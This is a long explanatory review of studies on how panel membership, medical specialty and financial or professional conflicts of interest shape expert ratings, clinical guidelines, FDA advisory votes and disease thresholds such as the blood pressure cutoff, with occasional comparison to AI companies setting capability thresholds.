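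Ratings can look more stable when the same panelists review them. For *The impact of patient preferences and costs*, researchers asked the members of two panels that had rated treatments for chronic back and neck pain in 2015 to review their ratings at home. The members changed only 4 percent of the ratings for back pain and 3 percent for neck pain. Seven of the nine back pain members changed nothing across 900 scenarios each. The members were probably revising their old answers, not rating every scenario afresh, so this is weak evidence that a panel starting again would reach the same verdicts.

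Chance can therefore account for a twofold difference in how many procedures two panels reject, but the differences in the cataract comparison are larger. The mixed panel that met in person called 19 times as many actual operations inappropriate as the ophthalmologists did, and about 16 times as many scenarios. The difference in actual operations is only about 19 patients against one, and a few common scenarios could account for it. The scenario figures are more reliable. The two mixed panels also provide a baseline, since they differed from each other by less than one percentage point.

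The other comparisons are harder to judge in this way, because an average rating or a general tendency to approve more scenarios cannot be compared directly with a kappa. Their results do go in the same direction, though. If specialty made no difference, a single-specialty panel would be as likely to be stricter as more lenient. It was more lenient for all three of the procedures with the clearest results (spinal manipulation, carotid surgery and cataract surgery), which would happen by chance one time in eight. That would not be convincing by itself, but the comparisons within panels point the same way. However, researchers may be more likely to publish studies that find a difference.

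### Other characteristics and newer evidence

Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, looked for every characteristic that might affect a panel's judgments and found 22 studies that compared individuals within groups and 30 that compared groups. Specialty was the only characteristic with a general effect. People whose own work was subject to performance criteria were also more critical of those criteria than other participants. Asking an AI company's staff to judge thresholds that their employer will have to meet resembles this situation, perhaps more closely than it resembles asking surgeons to rate an operation.

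Panels from different countries sometimes gave very different ratings, but there was no clear pattern by country. In 1997, Bernstein and colleagues reported that a US panel had rated 1.1 percent of angioplasty scenarios inappropriate, compared with 37 percent for a Dutch panel. The Dutch panel was probably the one McDonnell and colleagues had studied, whose members were all heart surgeons or cardiologists who performed angioplasty. If so, differences in medical practice between the two countries, or between the individual panelists, outweighed any tendency of doctors to favor procedures they perform. The later European panel showed no such consistent split by country, except that its Spanish members rated angioplasty higher than average for three of four conditions.

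Most of the direct comparisons between specialties date from 1991 to 2001. The review by Lawson and colleagues and the 2015 back and neck pain panels are more recent, but they mainly support the reliability of the method and provide little evidence of how large the performer effect is today. Doctors now have more trials for many of these procedures. Since similar panels agree more when the evidence is stronger, specialties may also disagree less than they did. The older results are a better guide to questions that still lack good evidence.

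### Whether performers simply know more

Performers may give higher ratings because they are right. A surgeon has seen hundreds of patients recover, whereas a primary care doctor may remember the few who came back with complications. Performers who join panels are also likely to be leaders in their field, with better results than most. Members are supposed to imagine an average surgeon, but leading surgeons could easily think of their own patients. Organizers can reduce this problem by stating the complication rate in the scenario. Matchar, Oddone and colleagues did this in *Influence of projected complication rates on estimated appropriate use rates*, where they asked a panel to rate carotid surgery at several rates of stroke and death.

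Doctors who perform a procedure may also rate it more highly for reasons other than greater knowledge. Doctors who believe in a procedure are more likely to take it up, and those who perform it usually earn money from it.

Superior knowledge cannot fully explain the ratings in the heart study. For chronic stable angina, surgeons rated bypass surgery 0.59 points higher than cardiologists did and angioplasty 1.22 points lower. The two specialties therefore differed by about 1.8 points on how the procedures compared. Surgeons may know more about bypass surgery and cardiologists more about angioplasty, but they cannot both be right about how the two compare for the same patients. Each specialty may be underrating the less familiar procedure, overrating the more familiar one, or both.

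Experts' ratings also do not closely match their own beliefs about benefits. In *Appropriateness of Care*, McClellan and Brook (1992) took 45 scenarios that a panel had rated for carotid surgery and asked the doctors to estimate the chances of outcomes such as a stroke within a year, with and without the operation. They used these estimates to calculate how appropriate surgery would be, and compared the results with the doctors' original ratings. The calculated and original ratings were significantly and positively correlated for only two of the eight doctors, and the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.45.

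For common scenarios, the experts' estimates of which patients faced higher risks agreed very well with the stroke rates researchers had observed. But they tended to expect poor outcomes for seriously ill patients with or without surgery. This implied that the operation would do little for those patients, yet the experts' overall ratings did not consistently reflect that. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that the rater has better information about the benefit. Most of the doctors in the study were inconsistent in this way, so the finding does not show that surgeons were less consistent than the others.

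There is stronger evidence that mixed panels can make sound judgments. Kravitz, Laouri and colleagues (1995), in *Validity of Criteria Used for Detecting Underuse of Coronary Revascularization*, studied 671 heart patients who met a panel's criteria for needing a procedure. Fitch and colleagues report that patients who had the procedure were less likely to die, after adjustment for other differences, and had less chest pain. But patients were not randomly assigned to treatment, so those who had the procedure may have been healthier in ways the adjustment missed.

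But a panel may be accurate even without members who do not perform the procedure. Bernstein and colleagues, who compared the US and Dutch panels in 1997, also checked both panels' ratings against a mathematical model of the likely outcomes. For angioplasty, the Dutch panel agreed with the model in 92 percent of cases and the US panel in 63 percent. The model depends on assumptions about outcomes and how much each one matters, so the comparison does not settle which panel was right.

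Randomized trials provide a better check on a panel's verdicts. When a mixed panel rated carotid surgery in 1984, only one trial of the operation existed, and six more followed over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, the results supported the panel's verdicts in 44 scenarios, which covered about 30 percent of the operations surgeons were performing, and contradicted none. Including doctors who did not perform the operation evidently had not led the panel to wrong verdicts in those scenarios. This does not show that surgeons alone would have done worse. Researchers would need to check which verdicts the trials supported in scenarios where a single-specialty panel and a mixed panel disagreed.

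## Experiments that vary who sits in the group

Most of the medical comparisons involved only two or three panels, so one unusual member or meeting could account for much of the difference between them. Researchers can reduce this problem by forming many groups and deciding each group's mix of members in advance. A team from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and University College London did this with 20 groups in England.

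### The English experiment

The groups rated treatments for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. These conditions had no national guidelines, and doctors often treated them in ways that did not match the research. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) describes 16 groups of about 11 people that met in person and four groups of about 46 that worked only by mail. Half of the groups of each type contained only general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors), and the other half had roughly equal numbers of GPs and mental health professionals.

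The team also varied what the groups knew and assumed. Half of the groups that met received a systematic review of the research, and half did not. Half had to assume the National Health Service's actual resources, and half an ideal level. Two groups worked under each combination of membership, review and resources, so the team could separate the effect of membership from the effects of the review and the resource assumptions. The mail groups all received the review and assumed realistic resources.

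Each person rated 64 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). One statement was that cognitive behavioral therapy is a good way to improve physical functioning in a patient with irritable bowel syndrome who shows symptoms of depression. The statements also covered behavioral therapy, brief psychodynamic interpersonal therapy (a short talking therapy) and antidepressants. As in the RAND/UCLA method, people rated the statements privately twice and saw their group's first ratings before giving their second. Only the groups that met discussed the statements between rounds.

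### Profession, age and sex

Carpenter and colleagues analyzed the ratings of the 346 people who completed both rounds. Profession made the largest difference. In the first round, GPs rated cognitive behavioral therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, a difference about as large as the widest gap between surgeons and cardiologists in the European heart study. GPs also rated behavioral therapy about 0.6 points lower and the other two treatments about 0.3 points higher.

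The team recruited some of the mental health professionals through the British Association of Behavioural and Cognitive Psychotherapists. Their enthusiasm for cognitive and behavioral therapy is consistent with doctors' tendency to favor procedures they perform.

Age and sex had smaller effects. Older participants were less favorable to treating chronic fatigue syndrome than irritable bowel syndrome, apparently because some doubted that chronic fatigue syndrome existed. Women gave higher ratings when they assumed ideal resources, but men did not. Carpenter and colleagues considered 18 possible interactions in each analysis without adjusting for the number of tests, so about one per analysis could look significant by chance. The result for women and resources is weak enough to be due to chance, but the link between profession and preferred treatment is much too strong. Carpenter and colleagues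 expected age and sex to matter only "at the margin".

### Why 64 ratings from one person are not 64 independent observations

Some people rate nearly everything high, and others rate nearly everything low. If a panel includes a surgeon who rates high, surgeons may seem to favor high ratings across hundreds of scenarios, even though all those ratings reflect one person's habits. Panelists who have met may also have influenced one another. Carpenter and colleagues criticize much of the earlier research for treating ratings from the same person or panel as independent, which generally makes results look more certain than they are.

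The size of the problem depends on *r*, the correlation between two ratings by the same person. When researchers compare the average ratings of different kinds of people, *m* ratings from one person are worth only this many independent ones:

*m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

In the English data, differences between people accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in first-round ratings that the model left unexplained, so *r* was about 0.19. Each person's 64 ratings were therefore worth about five independent ones. Treating all 64 as independent would make the comparison look about 3.6 times as precise as it was. Adding more scenarios would hardly help, because with this value of *r* one person's ratings can never be worth more than 5.4 independent ones. If the same value applied to the panel on aortic aneurysms, the 2,346 ratings from its three vascular surgeons would be worth about 16.

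Carpenter and colleagues used multilevel models, which allow for this. Such a model estimates how much people vary in their individual tendency to rate high or low, then compares the difference between professions with that variation. It can do the same for groups. The correction mostly affects how certain a difference is, not its size or direction. Earlier findings that performers give higher ratings may therefore be right, but those that ignored the problem are weaker evidence than their significance tests suggest. The English finding on profession is more secure because it remained under the stricter analysis.

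### How opinions changed between rounds

The best predictor of how much someone's rating would change was its distance from the group's median. For every point a first-round rating was away from the median, the second-round rating moved about 0.3 points toward it. Two members who began three points apart would therefore typically end about 2.1 points apart. People with more extreme views tended to move a smaller share of the distance to the median.

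The two professions also changed their minds differently. On cognitive behavioral therapy, mental health professionals moved 0.12 points further in favor than GPs did, after allowing for the pull of the median. On brief psychodynamic therapy, mental health professionals moved 0.21 points against, while GPs did not move. Combining these shifts with the pull of the median gives a rough estimate of how far apart the professions would be in a mixed group after the second round.

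| Treatment for chronic fatigue syndrome | GPs' ratings compared with mental health professionals', first round | Estimated difference, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioral therapy | 1.2 points lower | 1.0 points lower |
| Behavioral therapy | 0.6 points lower | 0.4 points lower |
| Brief psychodynamic therapy | 0.3 points higher | 0.4 points higher |
| Antidepressants | 0.3 points higher | 0.3 points higher |

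Most of the difference between the professions would remain after the process. Carpenter and colleagues report that in earlier studies, differences between clinicians who perform a procedure and other clinicians mostly stayed about the same or shrank, though in one study a mixed panel and a panel of surgeons moved further apart.

The influence of other members probably explains only part of the shift toward the median. Someone who gives an unusually high rating by chance will tend to give a more typical one next time, even without seeing anyone else's answer. The experiment had no group that rated the statements twice without this feedback, so it cannot separate this effect from persuasion.

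The reasons people give for changing their ratings also suggest that other members are only part of the cause. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, asked patients and health professionals why they had changed their ratings of what cancer trials should measure. The most common reason, at 23 percent, was having had time to reflect. Another 21 percent involved seeing the question from someone else's point of view, and about two thirds of those mentioned other people's scores. But people may not notice or admit that they followed the group.

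The English groups showed little sign of group polarization. Their ratings moved slightly toward the middle of the scale rather than toward the ends. Which group a person joined also made little difference. After accounting for the pull of the median and the features the team had varied, differences between groups explained less than half of 1 percent of the remaining variation in how ratings changed. But this is an average across all 64 statements, so a forceful member could still have swayed a group on a few of them.

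### Whether mixed groups reached different verdicts

The 16 groups that met reached verdicts that matched the published research in only 51 percent of 192 comparisons. Groups were more likely to agree with the research if they had received the literature review or were made up only of GPs. The assumed level of resources made no difference. Membership therefore affected some verdicts, and adding specialists moved groups away from the published evidence.

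One explanation is that specialists have more clinical experience to weigh against the research. Recordings of four of the meetings showed that members' clinical experience and beliefs about research influenced how they used the evidence. Groups also agreed with the research more often when it fitted what clinicians already believed. The specialists may sometimes have been right to disagree, since a trial may not have included patients like theirs. But the result suggests that a more varied or more specialized group won't necessarily follow the evidence more closely.

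The usual advice is still to mix disciplines. Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012) report in *Developing clinical practice guidelines* that mixed groups made more conservative recommendations than single-discipline groups in all five comparisons found by Hutchings and Raine. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that no gold standard exists for checking whether the more conservative recommendations were better. They favor mixed groups partly because clinicians need to resolve legitimate conflicts over values, and because a guideline needs the support of every discipline that will use it.

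Mixing the professions did not make the English groups noticeably more divided. *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) measured how far members' ratings were from their group's median and found no significant effect of membership, the literature review or assumed resources. People within each profession already differ so much that even a gap of 1.2 points between two halves of a group would increase the spread of ratings by only about 5 percent, and sixteen groups would probably be too few to detect that. A panel can therefore look no more divided than usual even when its two professions tend to give different ratings.

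### Limits of the English results

Few invitees took part. Among GPs, 5.8 percent joined the groups that met and 7.2 percent joined the mail groups. The figures for mental health professionals were 15.5 and 16.8 percent. The GPs who took part were typical of English GPs in age and sex, but they may have been unusually interested in these conditions. If interest affected the two professions differently, it could have widened or narrowed the gap between them.

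Researchers can choose whether a group includes psychotherapists, but they cannot randomly assign people to professions. Comparing GP-only groups with mixed groups is therefore experimental, while comparing individual GPs with mental health professionals is not. The professions differ in their training, their patients and people's reasons for joining them, which makes the gap hard to explain. This matters less when choosing a panel, because appointing a psychotherapist brings in all these differences together.

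The participants were also ordinary practitioners, chosen at random from professional lists, while many panels consist of recognized experts. Such experts might hold firmer views and change them less. The causes of the three conditions are unclear, which left plenty of room for judgment. Carpenter and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to conditions that doctors understand better.

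Small groups also give less stable results. In *Developing clinical guidelines*, Raine, Sanderson and Black report that larger mail surveys were more reliable but gave members less chance to clear up misunderstandings. They suggest keeping the small meeting, then sending a random sample of its ratings to a larger group with a similar mix of people to help show whether the results depended on who attended.

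### Changing whose views people see

Researchers can randomly assign whose opinions a person sees, though not the person's profession. In *The Effect of Panel Membership and Feedback on Ratings* (Campbell, Hann and colleagues, 1999), British family doctors and health care managers rated 240 possible measures of the quality of primary care. The managers gave significantly higher ratings than the doctors, whose work the measures would be used to assess. After the first round, half of each profession saw only their own profession's ratings, while the other half saw both professions' ratings. The other profession's ratings influenced those who saw them.

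A later set of trials, reported in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016), tested how much this can affect a final decision. Patients and health professionals rated items to choose what surgical trials should measure or what surgeons should tell patients. After the first round, some people saw only their own group's scores, and others saw the patients' and professionals' scores separately. An item stayed on the list if at least 70 percent of a group rated it from 7 to 9 and fewer than 15 percent rated it from 1 to 3.

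The two kinds of feedback led to different decisions on 3 to 22 percent of items, depending on the trial and the group. In the colorectal cancer trial, patients initially gave more importance than professionals did to measuring whether people passed blood. Among patients who then saw only other patients' scores, 79 percent rated it essential, compared with 55 percent of those who also saw the professionals' scores. On another item, the number of lymph nodes surgeons removed, patients moved away from the professionals' view. Professionals considered it more important than patients did, but patients who saw the professionals' scores were less likely than other patients to rate it essential.

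Some of the different decisions were probably due to chance. The 22 percent figure comes from two sets of about 40 patients, and with so few people the share giving high ratings can easily differ by 10 percentage points by chance. The evidence is more consistent that seeing both groups' scores helped patients and professionals agree. In all three trials, their agreement on which items to keep was 9 to 13 percentage points higher when they saw both groups' scores.

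Feedback seems to matter less when people agree from the start. In the breast reconstruction trial, where patients and professionals had similar priorities, feedback had little effect on scores. *The impact of panel composition and topic on stakeholder perspectives* (Khodyakov, Park and colleagues, 2022) also cites a 2018 trial by MacLennan and colleagues that found no evidence of a difference between three kinds of feedback where initial agreement was high.

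Khodyakov and colleagues randomly assigned patients and professionals to online discussion panels, either mixed or made up only of their own group, and asked them to rate the seriousness of 11 pregnancy outcomes. Patients changed 59 percent of their ratings in the mixed panel and 50 percent among other patients. Professionals changed 53 percent in the mixed panel and 58 percent among other professionals. Khodyakov and colleagues hypothesize that patients learn from professionals more readily than professionals learn from patients, but the overall differences were too uncertain to establish this. Panel membership had no clear effect on ratings of the most serious outcomes, such as infant death, which left little room for disagreement.

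Membership can also affect what a panel considers. Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development*, randomly divided physicians between two groups that were planning a guideline on brain scans for dementia. One group also included two people caring for a spouse, a person with mild cognitive impairment and a patient advocate. The two groups proposed largely similar questions, benefits and harms, but only the mixed group wanted the guideline to consider how quickly a patient would decline and when impairment would develop. In each group, four people did more than 80 percent of the talking, and in the mixed group all of these speakers were professionals. The study had only one group of each kind, so another set of physicians might have raised the same outcomes without patients present.

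## Guideline authors' interests and what they recommend

Financial interests are harder to study by experiment, because researchers cannot readily pay some doctors to advise a drug company and forbid others to do so. Most evidence therefore comes from recommendations that panels have already made. Researchers identify members' ties to companies and check whether panels favored those companies' products more often when members had such ties.

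A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or intellectual interest that could influence a panel member's judgment, whether or not it does. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2021) pooled 37 studies of 14,764 guideline authors and found that 45 percent had at least one financial conflict.

Researchers measured how common conflicts of interest are among guideline authors before they had good evidence of the conflicts' effect. In *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011) found only case studies in which a guideline happened to serve its authors' interests. In one survey they cite, 7 percent of guideline authors thought their own ties had influenced their conclusions, while 19 percent thought ties had influenced their colleagues' recommendations.

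### How strong the association is

The fullest summary is *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020), by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. It covers 21 studies of four kinds of document. For each kind, the reviewers calculated a risk ratio, which is the share of documents with financial conflicts that favored a drug or device, divided by the share of documents without conflicts that did. A ratio above 1 means favorable recommendations were more common in documents with conflicts.

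| Type of document | Documents compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

If guidelines without conflicts recommend a drug half the time, a risk ratio of 1.26 would mean that guidelines with conflicts recommend it 63 percent of the time. But the confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 47 to 85 percent. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) points out that this range includes the possibility that conflicts make favorable recommendations less likely. It also includes a large increase, and 86 guidelines are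 too few to tell which is right.

The interval for all four document types combined is narrower and excludes a ratio of 1, but the reviewers had not planned this combined analysis, and guidelines made up only about 6 percent of the documents in it. Applying the result to guidelines means assuming that money affects a panel much as it affects one professor writing an editorial. That assumption is more reasonable because all four estimates are in the same direction, though a panel has other members who can object.

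### How an association could arise without influence

Fifteen of the 21 studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as which drug they discussed. These differences alone could produce the whole association. Suppose 80 percent of guidelines recommend a good drug and 40 percent recommend a mediocre one, whoever writes them. Suppose also that the good drug's maker has more money to spend on advisers, so the good drug is the subject of 75 percent of the guidelines with conflicts but only 40 percent of those without. Guidelines with conflicts will then be favorable 70 percent of the time and those without 56 percent of the time, a risk ratio of 1.25 even though the conflicts did not affect any recommendation.

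Companies may also seek advice from the people who know most about a treatment, a possibility that *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) raises for US drug committees. If knowledge affects how favorable experts are, a comparison of members with and without ties will partly measure the effect of knowledge. Companies may also prefer advisers who already like their products, in which case the favorable opinion led to the financial tie.

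These explanations have different implications for choosing a panel. If the association arises because the documents discuss different drugs, replacing the authors would change nothing. If companies hire people who already favor their drugs, replacing those people would make the panel less favorable, even though the payments had not changed anyone's views.

Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control*, reduced the first problem by studying one disease. They compared the drugs recommended in each of 13 type 2 diabetes guidelines with its authors' disclosed interests, allowing for differences between the drugs. The proportion of authors with financial interests ranged from 0 to 94 percent across the guidelines. Norris and colleagues found no significant association between interests and recommendations, either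 for authors in general or for panel chairs.

The American Diabetes Association's guideline and one from Wisconsin's diabetes program each recommended patented drugs from 11 manufacturers. Fifteen of the Association's 16 authors had financial interests, while Wisconsin's five authors disclosed none.

But the study could easily have missed an effect. It counted a drug as recommended if the guideline considered it suitable for any group of patients, even with significant restrictions, so a drug counted the same whether a panel made it the first choice or allowed it only as a last resort. The study also covered only thirteen guidelines. Country made a clearer difference, since US guidelines had about five times the odds of recommending a given drug.

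Comparing members of the same panel avoids many of these difficulties, because they have seen the same evidence and are answering the same question. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* does this for a Japanese gout guideline. On one question, 17 of the 18 members without financial conflicts favored drug treatment, as did seven of the eight with conflicts. On another, two of the 18 favored it and none of the eight did. If anything, members with conflicts were slightly less likely to favor drugs, but there were only eight of them, so one vote changes their share by 12.5 percentage points.

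A guideline that changed its policy provides some evidence in the other direction. According to *ENGINE*, a project on guidelines for surgeons, strong recommendations fell from 27 percent to 5 percent of the total between two versions of the guideline, after stricter management of conflicts of interest. Most of the drop was in strong recommendations based only on low-quality evidence. The drop is large, but the underlying research and other parts of the process may also have changed between versions.

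### Votes on US drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether it should approve a drug. The FDA makes the final decision, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the agency agreed with its advisers in most cases from 2010 to 2021. The votes are useful to researchers because members with and without ties judge the same product at the same meeting.

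In 2006, researchers including Peter Lurie of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen reported on votes at 76 FDA advisory meetings. Members with ties to the drug's maker were no more likely than others to vote for the drug. Members with ties to a competitor were about 1.2 times as likely to vote for it, against the competitor's presumed interest. The FDA may have screened out people with the strongest ties to the maker, or doctors with ties to any drug company may tend to think well of the industry in general.

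The FDA then hired a consulting firm to extend the analysis. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, examined 172 meetings from 2001 to early 2008 and found no evidence that members tended to vote for their own financial interests. Excluding members with conflicts would have changed the outcome at seven of the 139 meetings that had at least one such member. Four outcomes would have been less favorable to the product and three more favorable, and only one would have changed from a majority in favor to a majority against. The FDA had a stake in this result because it had publicly argued that its members' interests did not bias their votes. But Public Citizen's researchers, who had no such stake, had found that removing members with conflicts would not have changed the outcome at any of their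 76 meetings.

Both studies treated everyone with a tie to the sponsor alike, whether or not they also had ties to its competitors. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) separated the two groups, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members who sat on advisory boards solely for the sponsor had nearly five times the odds of members with no ties.

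Odds ratios look larger than the differences they describe. If members without ties voted for the sponsor 60 percent of the time, an odds ratio of 1.49 would mean that members with ties did so 69 percent of the time. An odds ratio of 4.97 would mean 88 percent, which is still a large difference. But a company presumably invites people onto its advisory board partly because they already think its drug is promising, so we cannot tell from the votes how much the appointment itself changed their views.

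Later research has not settled the matter. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug*, found no association between conflicts of interest and votes in 476 votes cast at meetings from 1998 to 2018. For members with ties to the sponsor, they estimated an odds ratio of 1.18 (interval 0.56 to 2.39), which is compatible with the 1.49 from the larger study. Only 33 of the votes came from such members, all in 2005 or earlier. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies published up to 2022 and called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

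The evidence on members of the public who speak at the meetings is much more consistent. Gentilini and colleagues report that speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favorable testimony. Speakers choose whether to come, and a company can help its supporters attend, while committee members have to pass the FDA's checks. This difference suggests that how people come to take part in the meetings explains much of the association.

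Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, provide the strongest reason to doubt that conflicts explain the votes. They found that conflicts had a weak positive relation with voting for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, and a negative relation under a broader one. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than conflicts did under either definition. After an act of Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and members voted for approval more often.

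All these studies probably miss some ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied patient and consumer representatives, few of whom take money from companies directly. At 38 percent of meetings from 2013 to 2022, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that received drug company money. At 11 percent of meetings, the money came from the sponsor itself. If researchers count these representatives as having no conflict, and the ties do affect votes, the difference between members with and without conflicts will look smaller than it is.

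Experts with the strongest conflicts of interest may never get to vote. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, examined 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids. Conflict checks kept members out 15 times, and the FDA allowed only one member with a financial conflict to take part. Modern voting records are therefore weak evidence of what a committee full of people with strong ties would do.

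### Specialty as an interest

A surgeon who takes no money from companies still has an interest in how often doctors recommend surgery. Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, call this a professional interest, which includes protecting the role of one's profession. Their main example again involves heart surgeons and cardiologists. The EXCEL trial compared bypass surgery with stents, small tubes that cardiologists use to hold an artery open. After five years, more patients in the stent group had died, but the draft paper played this down. The chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned over it, and Europe's association of heart surgeons later withdrew from a guideline it had written jointly with the cardiologists.

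The Cochrane reviewers found only one study that related specialty to the recommendations in guidelines, and it covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening (confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists read the scans, so one would expect this direction from the ratings by performers. Lima and colleagues quote a larger figure from the original study, an odds ratio of 6.05, but the two are consistent. For example, both would result if 78 percent of the guidelines with radiologists recommended routine screening and 37 percent of the others did. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.57 to infinity because the study had so few guidelines.

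Even a precise result would be hard to interpret, because a radiology society that already supports screening will appoint radiologists to write its guideline. The experiments and split panels in earlier sections do not have this problem, so they are better evidence on the effect of specialty. The screening study found a clearer association between lead authors' recent publications and their recommendations. Those who had recently published more on breast cancer were more likely to recommend routine screening. This might reflect commitment to the field, knowledge of it, or both.

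The effects of specialty and industry payments are also difficult to separate. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues report that 57 percent of US physicians received at least one industry payment between 2013 and 2022. The share was 36 percent among general practitioners and 74 percent among specialists in blood diseases and cancer. A panel of specialists will therefore usually have more financial ties than a panel of generalists. If the specialists recommend more treatment, the reason could be their specialty or their financial ties.

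### Where panels draw the line between healthy and ill

Most of this research asks whether a panel favored a product. Panels that define diseases do something closer to setting an AI threshold, because they often choose a cutoff on a scale that has no natural break. Lowering the cutoff gives more people the disease and gives drug companies more customers. (For an AI company the incentive runs the other way, since a higher capability threshold means fewer models that need safeguards.)

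In *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013) examined how panels had redefined common conditions in the United States. They identified the most recent decisions on 14 conditions, made by 15 panels in 16 publications. All six researchers judged whether each set of changes would tend to widen the definition, so that more people counted as ill, or narrow it. Ten publications widened a definition, one narrowed a definition, and the effect of the other five was unclear.

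The panels widened definitions in several ways. Some created a category for people who did not yet have the disease, such as "pre-hypertension" for slightly raised blood pressure. Others lowered a threshold. A 2002 panel reduced the cholesterol level that counted as high, and a psychiatric panel stopped excluding recently bereaved people from a diagnosis of depression. Others adopted tests that detected a disease earlier or in more people, including tests for heart attacks and multiple sclerosis.

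None of the publications rigorously assessed the harm these changes might do, such as treating people who would never have become ill. Six of the 15 panels briefly mentioned possible harms, and only one referred to overdiagnosis. The panels gave reasons for worrying about missed disease but did little to estimate the harm of unnecessary diagnosis. A panel that leaves out that harm will tend to set its threshold too low.

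Among the 14 panels that made disclosures, an average of 75 percent of members had ties to drug, device or similar companies, and people with ties led 12 of the panels. Members with ties typically had ties to seven companies. On a panel that redefined chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, three companies that sold drugs for it each had ties to 11 of the 12 members.

It is unclear whether the ties caused the widening, because nearly all the panels had members with ties, leaving too few without ties for an adequate comparison. The only panel that disclosed no ties redefined diabetes, and the effect of its changes was unclear. The 2002 cholesterol panel widened its definition but did not state in its report whether members had ties. Only one panel narrowed a definition, that of anemia in kidney disease, and 15 of its 17 members had ties, a higher share than average.

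Comparing the panels also gives no evidence that ties led to wider definitions. Moynihan and colleagues list the proportion of members with ties for eight of the ten publications that widened a definition, and it averages 72 percent. The average is 73 percent for the six publications that narrowed a definition or had an unclear effect. These groups are tiny, and an unclear effect is not the same as no widening, so the comparison cannot rule out that ties influenced the panels. The study shows that ties and wider definitions occurred together, but not that one caused the other.

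Panels without financial ties might have widened many of the same disease definitions, because new tests had appeared and new research had shown that some people below the old cutoffs faced higher risks. Specialists who see the worst cases of a disease may also want to catch it early, whether or not they have financial ties.

### The blood pressure line

Doctors long diagnosed high blood pressure, or hypertension, at 140/90 mmHg. In 2003, a US panel kept that threshold but created a new category called "pre-hypertension". Nine of the panel's 11 members had ties to industry. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis, which all sold blood pressure drugs, each had ties to eight members.

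In 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for diagnosing hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. The change raised the share of American adults classified as having hypertension from about 32 percent to 46 percent. The American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the new threshold. The European societies for cardiology and hypertension kept 140/90 in their 2018 guideline, and revisions in 2024 and 2025 left the European and American thresholds unchanged.

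These bodies had largely the same trials available. The most prominent was SPRINT, a US trial published in 2015. Patients whose doctors aimed for an upper reading below 120 had fewer cardiovascular events and deaths than those whose doctors aimed for below 140, but more side effects, such as fainting and kidney injury. SPRINT measured blood pressure with automated devices, often with no staff in the room, which tends to give lower readings than measurement at an ordinary appointment. The European guideline cited this as a reason for caution in applying the results.

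SPRINT tested how far to lower blood pressure in people at raised risk, so it could not show at what blood pressure illness begins. To set a definition from its results, a panel has to weigh the strokes and heart attacks that treatment might prevent against the side effects and the burden of telling millions of people who feel well that they have a disease.

Specialty explains only part of the pattern. Family doctors preferred the higher threshold and American cardiologists the lower one, much as primary care doctors rate procedures lower than the specialists who perform them do. But European cardiologists agreed with the family doctors. An intellectual interest may have played a part in the United States, where Paul Whelton led both SPRINT's steering committee and the committee that wrote the 2017 guideline. *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice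 guidelines* notes that panelists are likely to believe the results of their own studies. They also know those studies best. The bodies differed in country, procedures and health system as well as in membership, so one case cannot separate these causes.

The gap between the two thresholds also overstates the practical disagreement, because the guidelines differed more on whom to diagnose with hypertension than on whom to treat. For people between 130 and 139, the American guideline recommended drugs mainly for those at higher cardiovascular risk, and changes in diet and exercise for the rest. The European guideline also allowed drugs in this range for some patients at very high risk.

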